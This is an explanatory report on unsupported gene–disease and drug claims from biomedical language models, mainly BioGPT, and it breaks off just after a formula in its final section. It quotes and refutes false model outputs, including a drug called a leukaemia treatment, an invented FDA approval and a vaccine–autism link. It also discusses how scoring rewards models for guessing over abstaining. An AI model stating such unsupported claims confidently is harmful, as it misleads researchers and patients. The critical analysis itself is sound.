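# Unsupported claims about genes and disease in text from biomedical language models, and how to check them against the literature

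## How biomedical language models write, and what it means for a claim to be supported

A biomedical language model is a program trained to write on biomedical text, mostly the abstracts of research papers. Researchers use such models to answer questions about papers, extract facts from them and draft new text. The output reads like published science. A typical sentence names a gene, adds a phrase such as "is associated with" and ends with a disease. The literature may support that claim, contradict it or contain no evidence for it. *Hallucination* is the usual name for fluent output that is false or unsupported. One common form is the templated claim, a stock sentence in which the choice of disease depends more on the sentence pattern than on the gene.

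### One token at a time

BioGPT, a Microsoft Research model that Luo, Sun and colleagues introduced in *BioGPT* (2022), is a convenient example because its makers published how they built it. It uses the 24-layer design of the medium-sized GPT-2, a general model that OpenAI released in 2019. BioGPT has 347 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Luo and colleagues trained it from scratch on PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free database of biomedical citations and abstracts. They collected every item updated before 2021, dropped those with a title but no abstract, and trained on the remaining 15 million.

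The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BioGPT has a vocabulary of 42,384 tokens. Given some text (the prompt), the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule selects one, the program appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. When the model computes which disease should end a sentence, the words "is associated with" are already in place, so the sentence needs a disease even if there is no correct one.

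Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/|D|) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(sⱼ | sⱼ₋₁, …, s₁)

Here D is the set of training texts, i runs over the texts, and sⱼ is the token at position j of a text. At every position, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose the next word in an abstract is "schizophrenia", and treat it as one token. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01.

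The training loss has no other terms, so an abstract whose finding was later overturned counts as much as one whose finding held up. Probability placed on the wrong disease raises the loss as much as the same probability placed on a correct synonym that the paper did not use. Training ran for 200,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, about 105 billion tokens counting repeats, and no step compared a statement with a database or another paper.

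Luo and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks where the prompt contains the source text. On PubMedQA, a set of research questions that come with an abstract, BioGPT answered 78.2% correctly after further training on the task. They tested closed-book writing, a different task in which the model has no source to consult, by giving it the names of drugs and drug targets, letting it continue, and looking at whether the text was meaningful and fluent. They reported no objective measure for this test and instead printed examples, some of which contain factual errors.

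BioGPT is a small model from 2022. General assistants also generate text token by token, but they are trained further to follow instructions and answer questions, whereas BioGPT only continues the text it is given. For *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had to rewrite their genomics questions as unfinished sentences for BioGPT, and it still could not interpret many of them. The assistants in the same comparison nearly always gave a relevant answer and sometimes responded that they could not answer, though they also gave wrong answers confidently. OpenAI's GPT-4o, since overtaken by newer models, made far fewer mistakes about gene names and locations when it could browse the web, but browsing did little for questions about individual DNA variants, probably because few web pages describe them.

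Newer systems search the literature as part of the task. The prompt in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) requires the model to list, for each article it relies on, the PubMed identifier, a word-for-word sentence from the abstract, and any special condition, such as "Only in murine models". A reader can look up all of these details, none of which BioGPT supplies with its sentences.

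### What "associated with" can mean

Geneticists use "gene X is associated with disease Y" for at least four different findings, and evidence for one does not support the others. One example is the gene CACNA1C, which encodes the main part of a calcium channel, a pore that lets calcium into heart and nerve cells.

The strongest kind of link between a gene and an inherited disease is that a change in the gene causes the disease. Changes in CACNA1C, for example, cause Timothy syndrome, a rare disorder with dangerous heart rhythms, fused fingers or toes and developmental problems. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a programme funded mainly by the US government, convenes expert panels to grade the evidence for such links. It had 45 active gene panels in April 2026 (Riggs, 2026, *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*). ClinGen grades the link between CACNA1C and Timothy syndrome "Definitive",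 for reasons recorded in GenCC (2025), a public collection of gradings from several organisations. Two variants, G406R and G402S, have occurred repeatedly as new mutations in patients, with more than 14 cases across 11 publications. The genetic evidence reached the maximum of 12 points before the panel had used all the papers.

A genome-wide association study provides much weaker evidence. It compares many people with and without a disease at many positions in the DNA to find versions that are more common among the patients. One such position is rs1006737, in the gene CACNA1C. The first study to suggest a link with bipolar disorder had 1,461 patients and 2,008 controls and found P = 1 × 10⁻⁴, far above the conventional threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. *CACNA1C hypermethylation is associated with bipolar disorder* describes how a larger study, with 4,387 patients and 6,209 controls, strengthened the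 case. For schizophrenia, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *CACNA1C (rs1006737) may be a susceptibility gene for schizophrenia*, pooled the existing studies because individual case–control comparisons had disagreed.

Common variants of this sort typically raise or lower a person's risk only slightly, and most carriers never fall ill. Naming a gene can also be an inference. *Functional Characterization of Schizophrenia-Associated Variation in CACNA1C* reports that, for most variants linked to schizophrenia, researchers have not yet established how the variant relates to the gene it acts on. The GWAS Catalog, a database of results from genome-wide studies, had passed one million associations by November 2025, according to its *Changes to associations tsv download file* (2025). A match in the catalog supports a sentence read as a claim about statistical association, but does not establish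 causation.

"Associated" can also refer to gene activity, as it does in the title of the hypermethylation paper. Methylation is a chemical marking of DNA that helps control how active a gene is, and it may differ in patients because of the illness or its treatment. Finally, the association may exist only in cells or animals. ClinGen tags a gene-disease pair "animal model only" when an animal model exists but nobody has put forward human genetic evidence.

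### One gene, two diseases

One gene can have well-established links to some diseases and poorly supported links to others, so defining "associated" is not enough to determine whether a claim is supported. OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders that experts write from the published literature, had 28,147 entries in April 2026. Its scientific director, Hamosh (2026), reports in *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes* that 30% of disease genes cause more than one recognisable condition.

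The sentence "CACNA1C is associated with Timothy syndrome" is just as fluent if the disease is changed to Brugada syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death, and some papers assert this second link. In 2007 researchers reported two Brugada patients with variants in the gene. Population data later showed that one of the variants, G490R, is too common in healthy people to be the cause. A 2010 study described nine variants, five of which also proved common. Laboratory tests did not strengthen the case, because common and rare variants could produce similar effects. ClinGen's panel reviewed the link in 2017 and again in February 2025, after newer patient studies had come out, and kept it at "Disputed", according to its GenCC record.

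Other authorities do not all agree. Genomics England's *Brugada syndrome and cardiac sodium channel disease*, a gene list for diagnostic testing, puts CACNA1C in its low-evidence category, but one of its reviewers followed ClinGen, so the rating is not fully independent. OMIM lists the condition as Brugada syndrome 3. GeneReviews' *CACNA1C-Related Disorders*, a chapter in an expert-written clinical reference, still included "Brugada syndrome with short QT" among the gene's disorders as of its September 2025 revision. (The QT interval is a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram.) A reader might therefore accept the model's sentence after checking GeneReviews, but would not after checking ClinGen. For a sentence that doesn't mention short QT, ClinGen looks like the better guide, because its panel weighed the reported variants against population data and explained its reasoning. A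 sentence that named the short-QT form would be harder to judge.

The same is true of genes other than CACNA1C. Laboratories used to test for Brugada syndrome with panels of 21 genes, all of which the literature had implicated. Lab Manager's *ClinGen Panel Evaluates Validity of Genes* reports that ClinGen's experts reviewed these genes and found definitive evidence for only one, SCN5A. A model can therefore write an unsupported claim by accurately repeating a published one.

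ClinGen's *Gene Clinical Validity Curation Process Standard Operating Procedure* (2022) sets out the grades, with examples as they stood in April 2022:

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitive | Repeated demonstration in research and diagnosis, generally at least two independent publications over at least three years | HTT and Huntington disease |
| Strong | At least two separate studies with strong evidence; 12 points or more | RAC2 and an immunodeficiency |
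| Moderate | Some convincing genetic evidence, perhaps without independent confirmation; 7 to 11 points | JPH2 and dilated cardiomyopathy |
| Limited | A plausible link with too little evidence for "Moderate" | TWIST1 and Sweeney-Cox syndrome |
| No Known Disease Relationship | No report of a causal role in people | PEX11A and peroxisome biogenesis disorder |
| Disputed | A published claim whose evidence no longer convinces, or conflicts | DPP6 and a neurodevelopmental disorder |
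| Refuted | Contrary evidence that significantly outweighs the support | RYR2 and arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy |

### False, contradicted, unsupported, too vague

The RYR2 claim in the last row is false, because every patient in the original reports turned out to have a different disease. If a model wrote that PEX11A mutations cause peroxisome biogenesis disorder, that claim would be unsupported, meaning that a search turns up no adequate evidence for it. Other genes in the PEX11A family do cause disease, but as of 2022 nobody had reported variants in PEX11A itself in affected people. The claim could still be true, and later research might show that it is.

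"Contradicted" is a narrower word that describes how a claim relates to the evidence a checker has found. One contrary abstract does not make a claim false if ten better studies support it. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) gives health claims one of three verdicts, "supported", "contradicted" or "unaddressed", and uses the last when the evidence is insufficient or does not bear on the claim. The template in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* has a place to record that no evidence was found, but it still requires a final verdict of "supported" or "refuted", and neither fits a claim like the one about PEX11A.

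Some claims are too vague to check against the literature. "CACNA1C plays an important role in disease" doesn't specify a disease or a kind of effect, so almost any paper on the gene could be cited as support and none could contradict it. *Med-V1* (2026), which describes a small model for matching biomedical claims to evidence, includes a separate yes-or-no prompt on whether a claim can be fact-checked.

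An error rate can depend more on how undecided claims are treated than on anything else. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up, and used another model to check claims from them. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. The error rate is therefore about 2% if undecided claims are excluded and about 32% if they are counted as errors. The articles covered general topics, so these percentages don't apply to claims about genes, but the treatment of undecided claims affects error rates there in the same way.

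An "unsupported" verdict also depends on how thoroughly someone searched. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, had two annotators check 1,448 medical claims from tweets against PubMed. The annotators read the titles and abstracts of the first five results, then had three minutes to refine the search. They found no usable evidence for 30.9% of the claims, and evidence that wholly or partly refuted only 6.7%. They were confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of the claims without it. They thought the search was hopeless for about a quarter, because those claims were ambiguous or too general.

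Checking a claim against abstracts alone can miss supporting evidence that appears only in the full text of the cited article. For this reason, two annotators who reviewed 100 of the Med-V1 model's verdicts on claims from clinical guidelines needed a separate "not enough information" category.

Differences in terminology also make it harder to find evidence for a claim. In the tweet study, annotators had to reword their search for 244 of the 1,001 claims they managed to check, often just by replacing a colloquial term with a formal one. Genes also have several names, and a search for one can miss papers that use another. *Integrating AI-powered text mining from PubTator into the manual curation workflow* describes how PubTator, a tool from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, addresses this by finding the genes, diseases and chemicals in a paper and mapping each to a standard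 identifier.

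## The false sentences in BioGPT's own published examples

In the paper that introduced BioGPT, Luo and colleagues printed twelve passages that the model wrote without consulting any sources. A reader can disprove claims in several of them with a drug label or the abstract of an older paper.

Seven of the passages come from the test on the names of drugs and drug targets. Luo and colleagues took the names from KD-DTI, a dataset of interactions between drugs and the proteins they act on, and gave the same names to GPT-2 for comparison. The other five passages continue prompts about COVID-19 that the researchers typed in themselves. They decoded with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step instead of drawing words at random. The errors are therefore close to the continuations that the model rated most probable, and random sampling cannot explain them.

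BioGPT easily beat GPT-2 by the test's standard of meaningful and fluent text. When the input was "CP-673451", the code name of an experimental drug, GPT-2 counted up to 50. It treated "BIIB-021", another experimental drug, as the name of a PDF file. Luo and colleagues concluded that BioGPT could still produce text that "describes the names or is highly related to them". But BioGPT described both CP-673451 and BIIB-021 as the wrong kind of drug. Its errors are easier to mistake for pharmacology than GPT-2's string of numbers because they read like the opening of a real abstract.

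### Checking the examples one by one

Published sources settle most of the drug claims. *Development of apricitabine halted without finding backer for Phase 3* (HIV Treatment Bulletin, 2010) covers apricitabine. *Antiangiogenic and antitumor activity of a selective PDGFR tyrosine kinase inhibitor, CP-673,451* (Roberts, Whalen and colleagues, 2005) describes CP-673451. The drug database of NCATS, a US government research centre, has an entry for BIIB-021. AstraZeneca's US label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, covers bicalutamide, a prostate cancer drug sold as Casodex. A 2020 notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, covers hydroxychloroquine.

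| Input | What BioGPT wrote | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apricitabine | An approved drug for leukaemia and a related bone-marrow disease | HIV Treatment Bulletin: an HIV drug whose developer closed the programme in 2010 | False |
| CP-673451 | Inhibits neutrophil elastase and cathepsin G; reduces inflammation | Roberts and colleagues: inhibits PDGFR-beta, a receptor involved in tumour growth | False |
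| BIIB-021 | Blocks the bradykinin B2 receptor; works in rat arthritis | NCATS: binds Hsp90, a cancer target | False |
| "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is" | Hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA approved for COVID-19 in March 2020 | FDA: an emergency authorisation, later revoked | False |
| Bicalutamide | Blocks the androgen receptor; approved for three uses in prostate cancer | AstraZeneca: same mechanism, but one approved use in the US, alongside a second drug | Mechanism right, US approvals wrong |
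| Xylazine | A veterinary sedative and painkiller that acts on alpha-2 receptors | Standard pharmacology agrees | Right about what the drug is |
| JAK-3 | A Janus kinase with a role in five general processes | The same list would fit many kinases | Too vague to refute |
| COVID-19 | More than 800,000 cases and more than 800,000 deaths by 11 March 2020 | Nearly every confirmed patient would have died | False on its face |
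| Omicron variants of SARS-CoV-2 | Highly pathogenic in mice and ferrets | The training data ended before Omicron appeared | No study behind it |

The passage on apricitabine is wrong about the drug's chemistry, the disease it was developed for and its approval status. It describes apricitabine as an oral prodrug (a compound that the body converts into the active drug) of 5-aza-2′-deoxycytidine, and adds two partner drugs and the risk grade of the patients who should receive it. Apricitabine actually blocks reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself. Its developer, the Australian company Avexa, shut the programme on 10 May 2010, and later plans to revive it did not lead to approval. A correct description was published long before BioGPT's training data ended, for instance in the 2012 review *The Need for Development of New HIV-1 Reverse Transcriptase and Integrase Inhibitors*.

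BioGPT's sentence fits decitabine much better than apricitabine. Decitabine's chemical name is 5-aza-2′-deoxycytidine, and in July 2020 the FDA approved an oral combination of decitabine and cedazuridine for myelodysplastic syndromes, the bone-marrow disease in BioGPT's sentence (FDA, 2020). Apricitabine and decitabine are both altered forms of the same DNA building block, and their names share an ending. BioGPT may have described the better-known drug in place of the rarer one, though a single output isn't enough to establish that.

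The correct parts of the passages on CP-673451 and BIIB-021 would fit almost any experimental drug. BioGPT accurately called CP-673451 "potent, selective, and orally active". Roberts and colleagues measured half-maximal inhibition at 1 nanomole per litre, a very low concentration. *Small-Molecule Inhibitors of the Receptor Tyrosine Kinases*, a 2014 review, reports that the compound has a 450-fold to 5,000-fold preference for PDGFR-beta over related receptors. Researchers have also given it to rats by mouth, according to *Small Molecule Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors (TKIs) for Glioblastoma Treatment*. But BioGPT named the wrong target, elastase, which is an enzyme that white blood cells release during inflammation. The rest of the passage follows from that mistake and describes experiments on inflamed rat lungs, whereas the real experiments tested the compound against tumours in mice. The error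 is harder to notice because the passage is internally consistent.

BioGPT made the same kind of error with BIIB-021. It correctly described the drug as "orally active" and "non-peptide", but wrongly tied it to a receptor for bradykinin, a substance involved in inflammation, and to two rat models of arthritis. BIIB-021 binds Hsp90, a protein that keeps other proteins working, including some that drive cancers. *Overcoming cancer drug resistance through small-molecule targeting of HSP90 and HSP70* reports that the drug reached phase II trials before its development stopped.

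One search would have exposed this error, because NCATS lists a 2009 paper whose title describes BIIB021 as an inhibitor of "the heat shock protein Hsp90". The title spells the drug's name without the hyphen used in the prompt. Similarly, the prompt omitted the comma that Roberts and colleagues used in CP-673,451. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the spelling affected the output. The model may also make errors about rare names because its training text contains little about them.

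Bicalutamide is harder to judge because BioGPT wrote "approved" without naming a country. The US label covers one stage of metastatic prostate cancer, at 50 mg a day with a hormone-suppressing drug, and rules out the 150 mg dose. BioGPT listed three uses, including early-stage cancer, and attached to all of them a condition about docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, that is not in the US indication. In South Africa, the product information from AstraZeneca (2020) recommends 150 mg for some locally advanced cancers that have not spread. These cancers are not "early-stage", but a checker who used only the US label would wrongly conclude that no regulator had accepted the drug for non-metastatic disease.

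The xylazine example is the most accurate, at least on the drug's class and use. The rest of that passage is a claim that research is lacking on the drug's effects on the heart and nervous system in dogs. A drug label can't confirm or refute this, so a checker would have to search the veterinary literature and decide how many studies are enough.

Readers can see that the COVID-19 figures are wrong without checking an outside source. A second passage, which starts from "SARS-CoV-2", gives more than 390,000 infections and more than 250,000 deaths. That would mean nearly two in three infected people died, and the death count does not fit the 800,000 in the other passage.

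BioGPT wrote that Omicron variants "have been shown to be highly pathogenic in mice and ferrets". Whatever later experiments found, the model cannot have learned this from a study of the variant, which appeared in late 2021, after the training data ended. Luo and colleagues acknowledged this gap for both BioGPT and GPT-2, but their only comment on the output was that BioGPT's text was more fluent and relevant than GPT-2's.

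### Hydroxychloroquine

Luo and colleagues counted one of the false answers as a success. They prompted BioGPT with "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is", and it answered with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. They pointed out that MedlinePlus, a US government health site, also mentions the drug. BioGPT then wrote that the FDA approved hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020, and that the European Medicines Agency did so in April and again in May.

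For the US, the sentence gives the right month but the wrong legal status. On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation, which let doctors give donated hydroxychloroquine to certain hospitalised patients who could not join a trial. FDA's *Fact Sheet for Patients and Parent/Caregivers* (2020), of the same date, told patients that there was no FDA-approved product for COVID-19. The agency revoked the authorisation on 15 June 2020, according to the Indian Health Service's *Hydroxychloroquine Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for the treatment of COVID-19 Revoked* (2020). By then a large randomised trial in hospitalised patients had found that the drug did not reduce deaths or speed up recovery.

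MedlinePlus doesn't support the answer either. In 2023, the news site Futurism found a warning on the page that the drug was unlikely to work against COVID-19 and could cause an irregular heartbeat. Hoifung Poon, who helped develop BioGPT, told Futurism that the training data predated most studies of effective treatments and that the paper cited MedlinePlus "to verify that the generation is not from hallucination".

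The training date is a weak excuse, since the FDA had revoked the authorisation six months before the data ended. The appeal to MedlinePlus works only if "hallucination" means naming a drug that no source connects with the disease. Poon is right in that sense, because doctors did try hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. But this shows only that sources mention the drug and the disease together, which a page warning against the drug would also do.

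Three of the twelve passages contain the phrase "approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the treatment of", applied to apricitabine, hydroxychloroquine and the COVID-19 drug remdesivir. The claims about apricitabine and hydroxychloroquine are false.

### JAK-3 and the sentence that fits many genes

Only one of the prompts, "Janus kinase 3 (JAK-3)", names a gene product. JAK-3 is a kinase, an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. BioGPT wrote that JAK-3 belongs to the Janus kinase family and "plays an important role" in regulating cell proliferation, differentiation, survival and migration, and angiogenesis, the growth of new blood vessels. The family membership is correct, but the prompt already included the family name.

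The list of processes could describe many proteins. The second half of the sentence would be at least as well supported if it named PDGFR, the real target of CP-673451, instead of JAK-3, since the glioblastoma review describes PDGFR signalling as crucial for cancer growth and angiogenesis. People write similar sentences. The abstract of *SU14813* (2006), on an experimental cancer drug, begins by saying that four kinases have "diverse and major roles in angiogenesis, tumor growth, and metastasis". BioGPT was trained on millions of abstracts, so it is unsurprising that it can produce such a sentence.

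The JAK-3 sentence would be hard to refute by experiment. "Important" has no threshold, "regulation" covers both increases and decreases, and BioGPT gave no cell type, species or disease. Even if a laboratory found that skin cells migrate normally without JAK-3, the sentence could still be true, because the effect might appear in some other tissue. By contrast, one good experiment could count against "T cells do not develop without JAK-3", because that version specifies a cell type and an outcome.

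Like the vague claim about CACNA1C, the sentence would do well in a literature check, because any paper in which JAK-3 affected cell growth would support part of it. The reader would still not know what distinguishes JAK-3 from other kinases.

We can't tell from one example whether this is a templated claim. Testing that would mean giving BioGPT the names of other kinases and seeing whether it listed the same five processes, and Luo and colleagues include no second kinase among their examples. None of the twelve passages links a gene to a disease. The closest is the apricitabine passage, in which BioGPT follows a drug's name with a stock phrase about approval and then the wrong diseases.

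### The press test of March 2023

Microsoft Research promoted BioGPT on Twitter in early 2023 by saying it had "achieved human parity". The accuracy figures in the paper come from tasks that supply the source text, whereas people who tried the model online could ask it anything. Futurism tried it and published the results on 7 March, according to *Hospital ghosts?*, a summary of the story in Becker's Hospital Review.

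When asked how many ghosts haunt an American hospital, BioGPT generated an average of 1.4 and attributed it to nonexistent data from the American Hospital Association. Like the hydroxychloroquine prompt, the question presupposed that there was something to find.

Futurism also asked BioGPT about vaccines and autism in three slightly different wordings. The first answer was that vaccines were "one of the possible causes of autism". The second was a correct denial, followed by the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had left the US market because of concerns about autism. The third contained another false claim, that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had recently reported a possible link. A checker has to split a passage into separate claims because a single verdict on the second answer, for example, would hide either its true part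 or its false one.

Microsoft declined to directly answer Futurism's questions about accuracy. A spokesperson said BioGPT was a tool to help researchers use the literature and was not meant for diagnosing patients. Poon replied, "BioGPT is a research project," and said the team had released it so that others could reproduce the work. He said it could find information in papers but was not designed to weigh evidence.

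This is a reasonable defence of publishing the code. Katie Link, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosted an online version, agreed that outside access was valuable because people would otherwise have to take Microsoft's word for the model's performance. But Link also wanted a clear disclaimer, which BioGPT lacked at the time. The argument is a weak defence of the published examples, since researchers are the readers most likely to look up a compound such as CP-673451.

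The press test is weaker evidence than the examples in the paper. Futurism did not report how many questions it asked or what decoding settings the model used, and it chose subjects likely to produce striking answers. Few readers would believe a claim about hospital ghosts, but the model's own developers missed the problem in the apricitabine passage. Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, even picked apricitabine as an example of a therapy that BioGPT can describe.

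### Why the examples give no error rate

About half of the twelve passages are false, but that fraction is a poor estimate of BioGPT's error rate because Luo and colleagues did not explain how they chose the seven drug and target names. Developers usually print examples that flatter their model, in which case the true rate would be higher. But several of the names are rare ones that bring out the contrast with GPT-2, and BioGPT may make the most mistakes on rare names, so the true rate could also be lower.

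The cases show that a biomedical model can write false claims in the style of a published finding, and that its own developers can overlook them when they read for fluency. To find out how often the model writes false claims, someone would need to choose the names by a fixed rule, look up every claim in every output, and decide in advance how to score a sentence like the one about JAK-3. The KD-DTI test set has about 1,300 documents, so Luo and colleagues had enough names for such a count, but they did not report one.

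## Why training on text produces fluent claims without support

Luo and colleagues trained BioGPT to predict the wording of abstracts, which makes some errors likely. A mathematical proof links this kind of training to false statements about rarely mentioned facts. A simpler but unproven argument may explain why generated text names the same few diseases after so many genes.

### Likely wording and truth

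In BioGPT's training formula, the logarithms for all the tokens in a text add up to the logarithm of the whole text's probability, so a shorter formula describes the same goal:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the frequency of each text x in the source, p̂ is the probability the model gives it, and E means the average. L is smallest when p̂ equals p. The best possible model therefore reproduces the frequencies of the source text, whether or not that text is true.

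Suppose the words "variants in gene X are associated with" occur 100 times in the training text, 60 times before "asthma" and 40 times before "eczema". A model that gives these diseases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67. Suppose also that the asthma studies were small and poor, and the eczema studies large and careful. A model that gave asthma 0.1 and eczema 0.9 to reflect the quality of the studies would have a higher average penalty, 1.42.

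Whether a claim is true affects the training loss only through what people wrote. For a well-studied gene such as HTT, that is often enough for the model to make correct claims, because abstracts repeatedly link the gene to Huntington disease.

A model that writes one token at a time could, in principle, avoid starting a sentence that it can't finish correctly. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents has an equivalent set of next-token probabilities. They accept that writing token by token may still trap real models, whose computing power is limited, into making unsupported claims. For example, a model that has already written "is associated with" has to add a disease.

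### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model can learn from error-free text, predict it well and still have to write falsehoods. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear in the source text with the same frequency on average.

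If 200 out of 1,000 statements sampled for the training text appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 20% of the next statements from the same source will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to put about 20% of its probability on statements that weren't in its training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. A model could avoid these falsehoods by repeating its training text word for word, but it would then give new statements no probability and would not be calibrated.

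Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know". They published the same bound again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026):

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, err is the model's error rate and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in training, divided by N. E now stands for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. δ measures miscalibration, which training like BioGPT's tends to keep small. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

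The conditions are strict. Every question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is random and independent of the other answers. The training examples contain no errors, and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

As an invented example, suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each question has 999 possible wrong answers, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With 100 million training examples, the two corrections are about 0.002 and 0.015, so the model must get at least 18% of its answers wrong. With one million examples, the second correction grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 8%. With 100,000 examples, the bound drops below zero and no longer guarantees any errors, although the real error rate could still be high. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate close to the singleton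 rate, so these assumptions can't yield a much higher minimum.

Their proof relates a model's error rate in writing to its error rate in sorting valid statements from errors. The sorting task uses an equal mixture of valid statements from the source and random errors, and a statement is classed as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, minus small corrections. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can sort it well and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern that would help a model tell a person's correct birthday from the 364 wrong ones.

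Gene–disease links meet the theorem's conditions only in part. They are less arbitrary than birthdays, because a gene that is active in heart muscle is a better candidate for a rhythm disorder than for eczema. A model can therefore beat chance even on a gene it has rarely seen. Many genes cause more than one disease, and researchers describe the same link in many ways. The literature also contains errors, though the theorem assumes it has none. Kalai and colleagues expect both varied wording and errors in the training text to raise the error rate. But none of these papers measured the singleton rate of gene–disease statements in PubMed, so the bound can't yet be calculated for biomedicine.

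Even that number wouldn't explain every error. Apricitabine had been in the literature for years when BioGPT described it as a leukaemia drug. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle, the invented references that language models are notorious for. Real books and articles usually appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate should be low. The researchers suggest that the model itself may be at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. BioGPT has about 23 parameters for each abstract in its training data, so it may well have stored rare drug names badly too.

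Kalai and Vempala's proof also uses "hallucination" in an unusual sense. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the proof's framework defines truth only as membership of the source. A disputed claim, such as the link between CACNA1C and Brugada syndrome, counts as a fact if the source contains it, while a correct claim that the source would never contain counts as a hallucination. The theorem therefore applies better to unsupported claims than to false ones.

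Das and Srivastava also proved that the result holds even if the model isn't calibrated. In the same framework, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will very probably hallucinate, and more training data alone can't prevent it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained a very simple model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

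Miao and Kearns then trained four existing language models further on invented biographies. One was GPT-2 medium, whose design BioGPT uses. Data with fewer one-off facts again led to fewer falsehoods, but the relationship varied so much with the model and the data that they treated the bound only as a qualitative guide.

They also tested whether poorer calibration could reduce falsehoods, as the theory allows, by repeating a small part of the training data to make the models overconfident about it. In T5-small, a small Google model, repeating 5% of the examples late in training cut the rate of falsehoods by roughly 40%. The two GPT-2 models improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early; late repetition made them worse.

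### Why models guess when they could abstain

The theorem does not make false statements inevitable in every system, and Kalai and Vempala warned against reading it that way, despite their paper's title. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Such a program doesn't contradict the bound, because it predicts ordinary text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the research, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

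This reply is more useful for assistants than for BioGPT, which only continues text in the style of an abstract. Abstracts sometimes describe a gene's function as unknown, but the bound already covers training text with many such statements, so they would not solve the problem by themselves.

Further training can teach a model to abstain, but how well this works varies widely. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer for unknown species. The models answered "NA" 66% of the time and assigned the nonexistent microbe to a category 33.6% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano assigned a category in 0.5% of its answers, and Meta's much smaller llama-3.2-3b-instruct did so in 92%.

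Kalai and colleagues blame unsupported claims on the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of naming the right disease can expect 0.1 points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. If tests deducted three points for each wrong answer, the same guess would score −2.6 points on average, and guessing would beat abstaining only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. In their 2025 paper, they examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

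The 2026 paper adds an experiment with four assistants and 4,326 factual questions. Each assistant answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. For Grok 4, a model from xAI, this reduced accuracy from 49% to 36%, which would appear as a decline on an ordinary leaderboard. When each wrong answer was penalized by one point, the same change raised its average score from 0.02 to 0.21. The other three assistants showed the same pattern.

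So ordinary scoring penalises a method that reduces errors. It's less certain that scoring is the main reason models guess, because the experiment did not train any model under different rules. Scoring also can't explain BioGPT's errors in closed-book writing, since nobody graded that text during training. For assistants that search the literature, scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing useful.

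### A simple model of templated claims

The singleton argument concerns how many statements will be false, but not which diseases they will name. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate a possible explanation of templated claims.

P(disease | gene, template) ∝ P(disease | template) × K(gene, disease)

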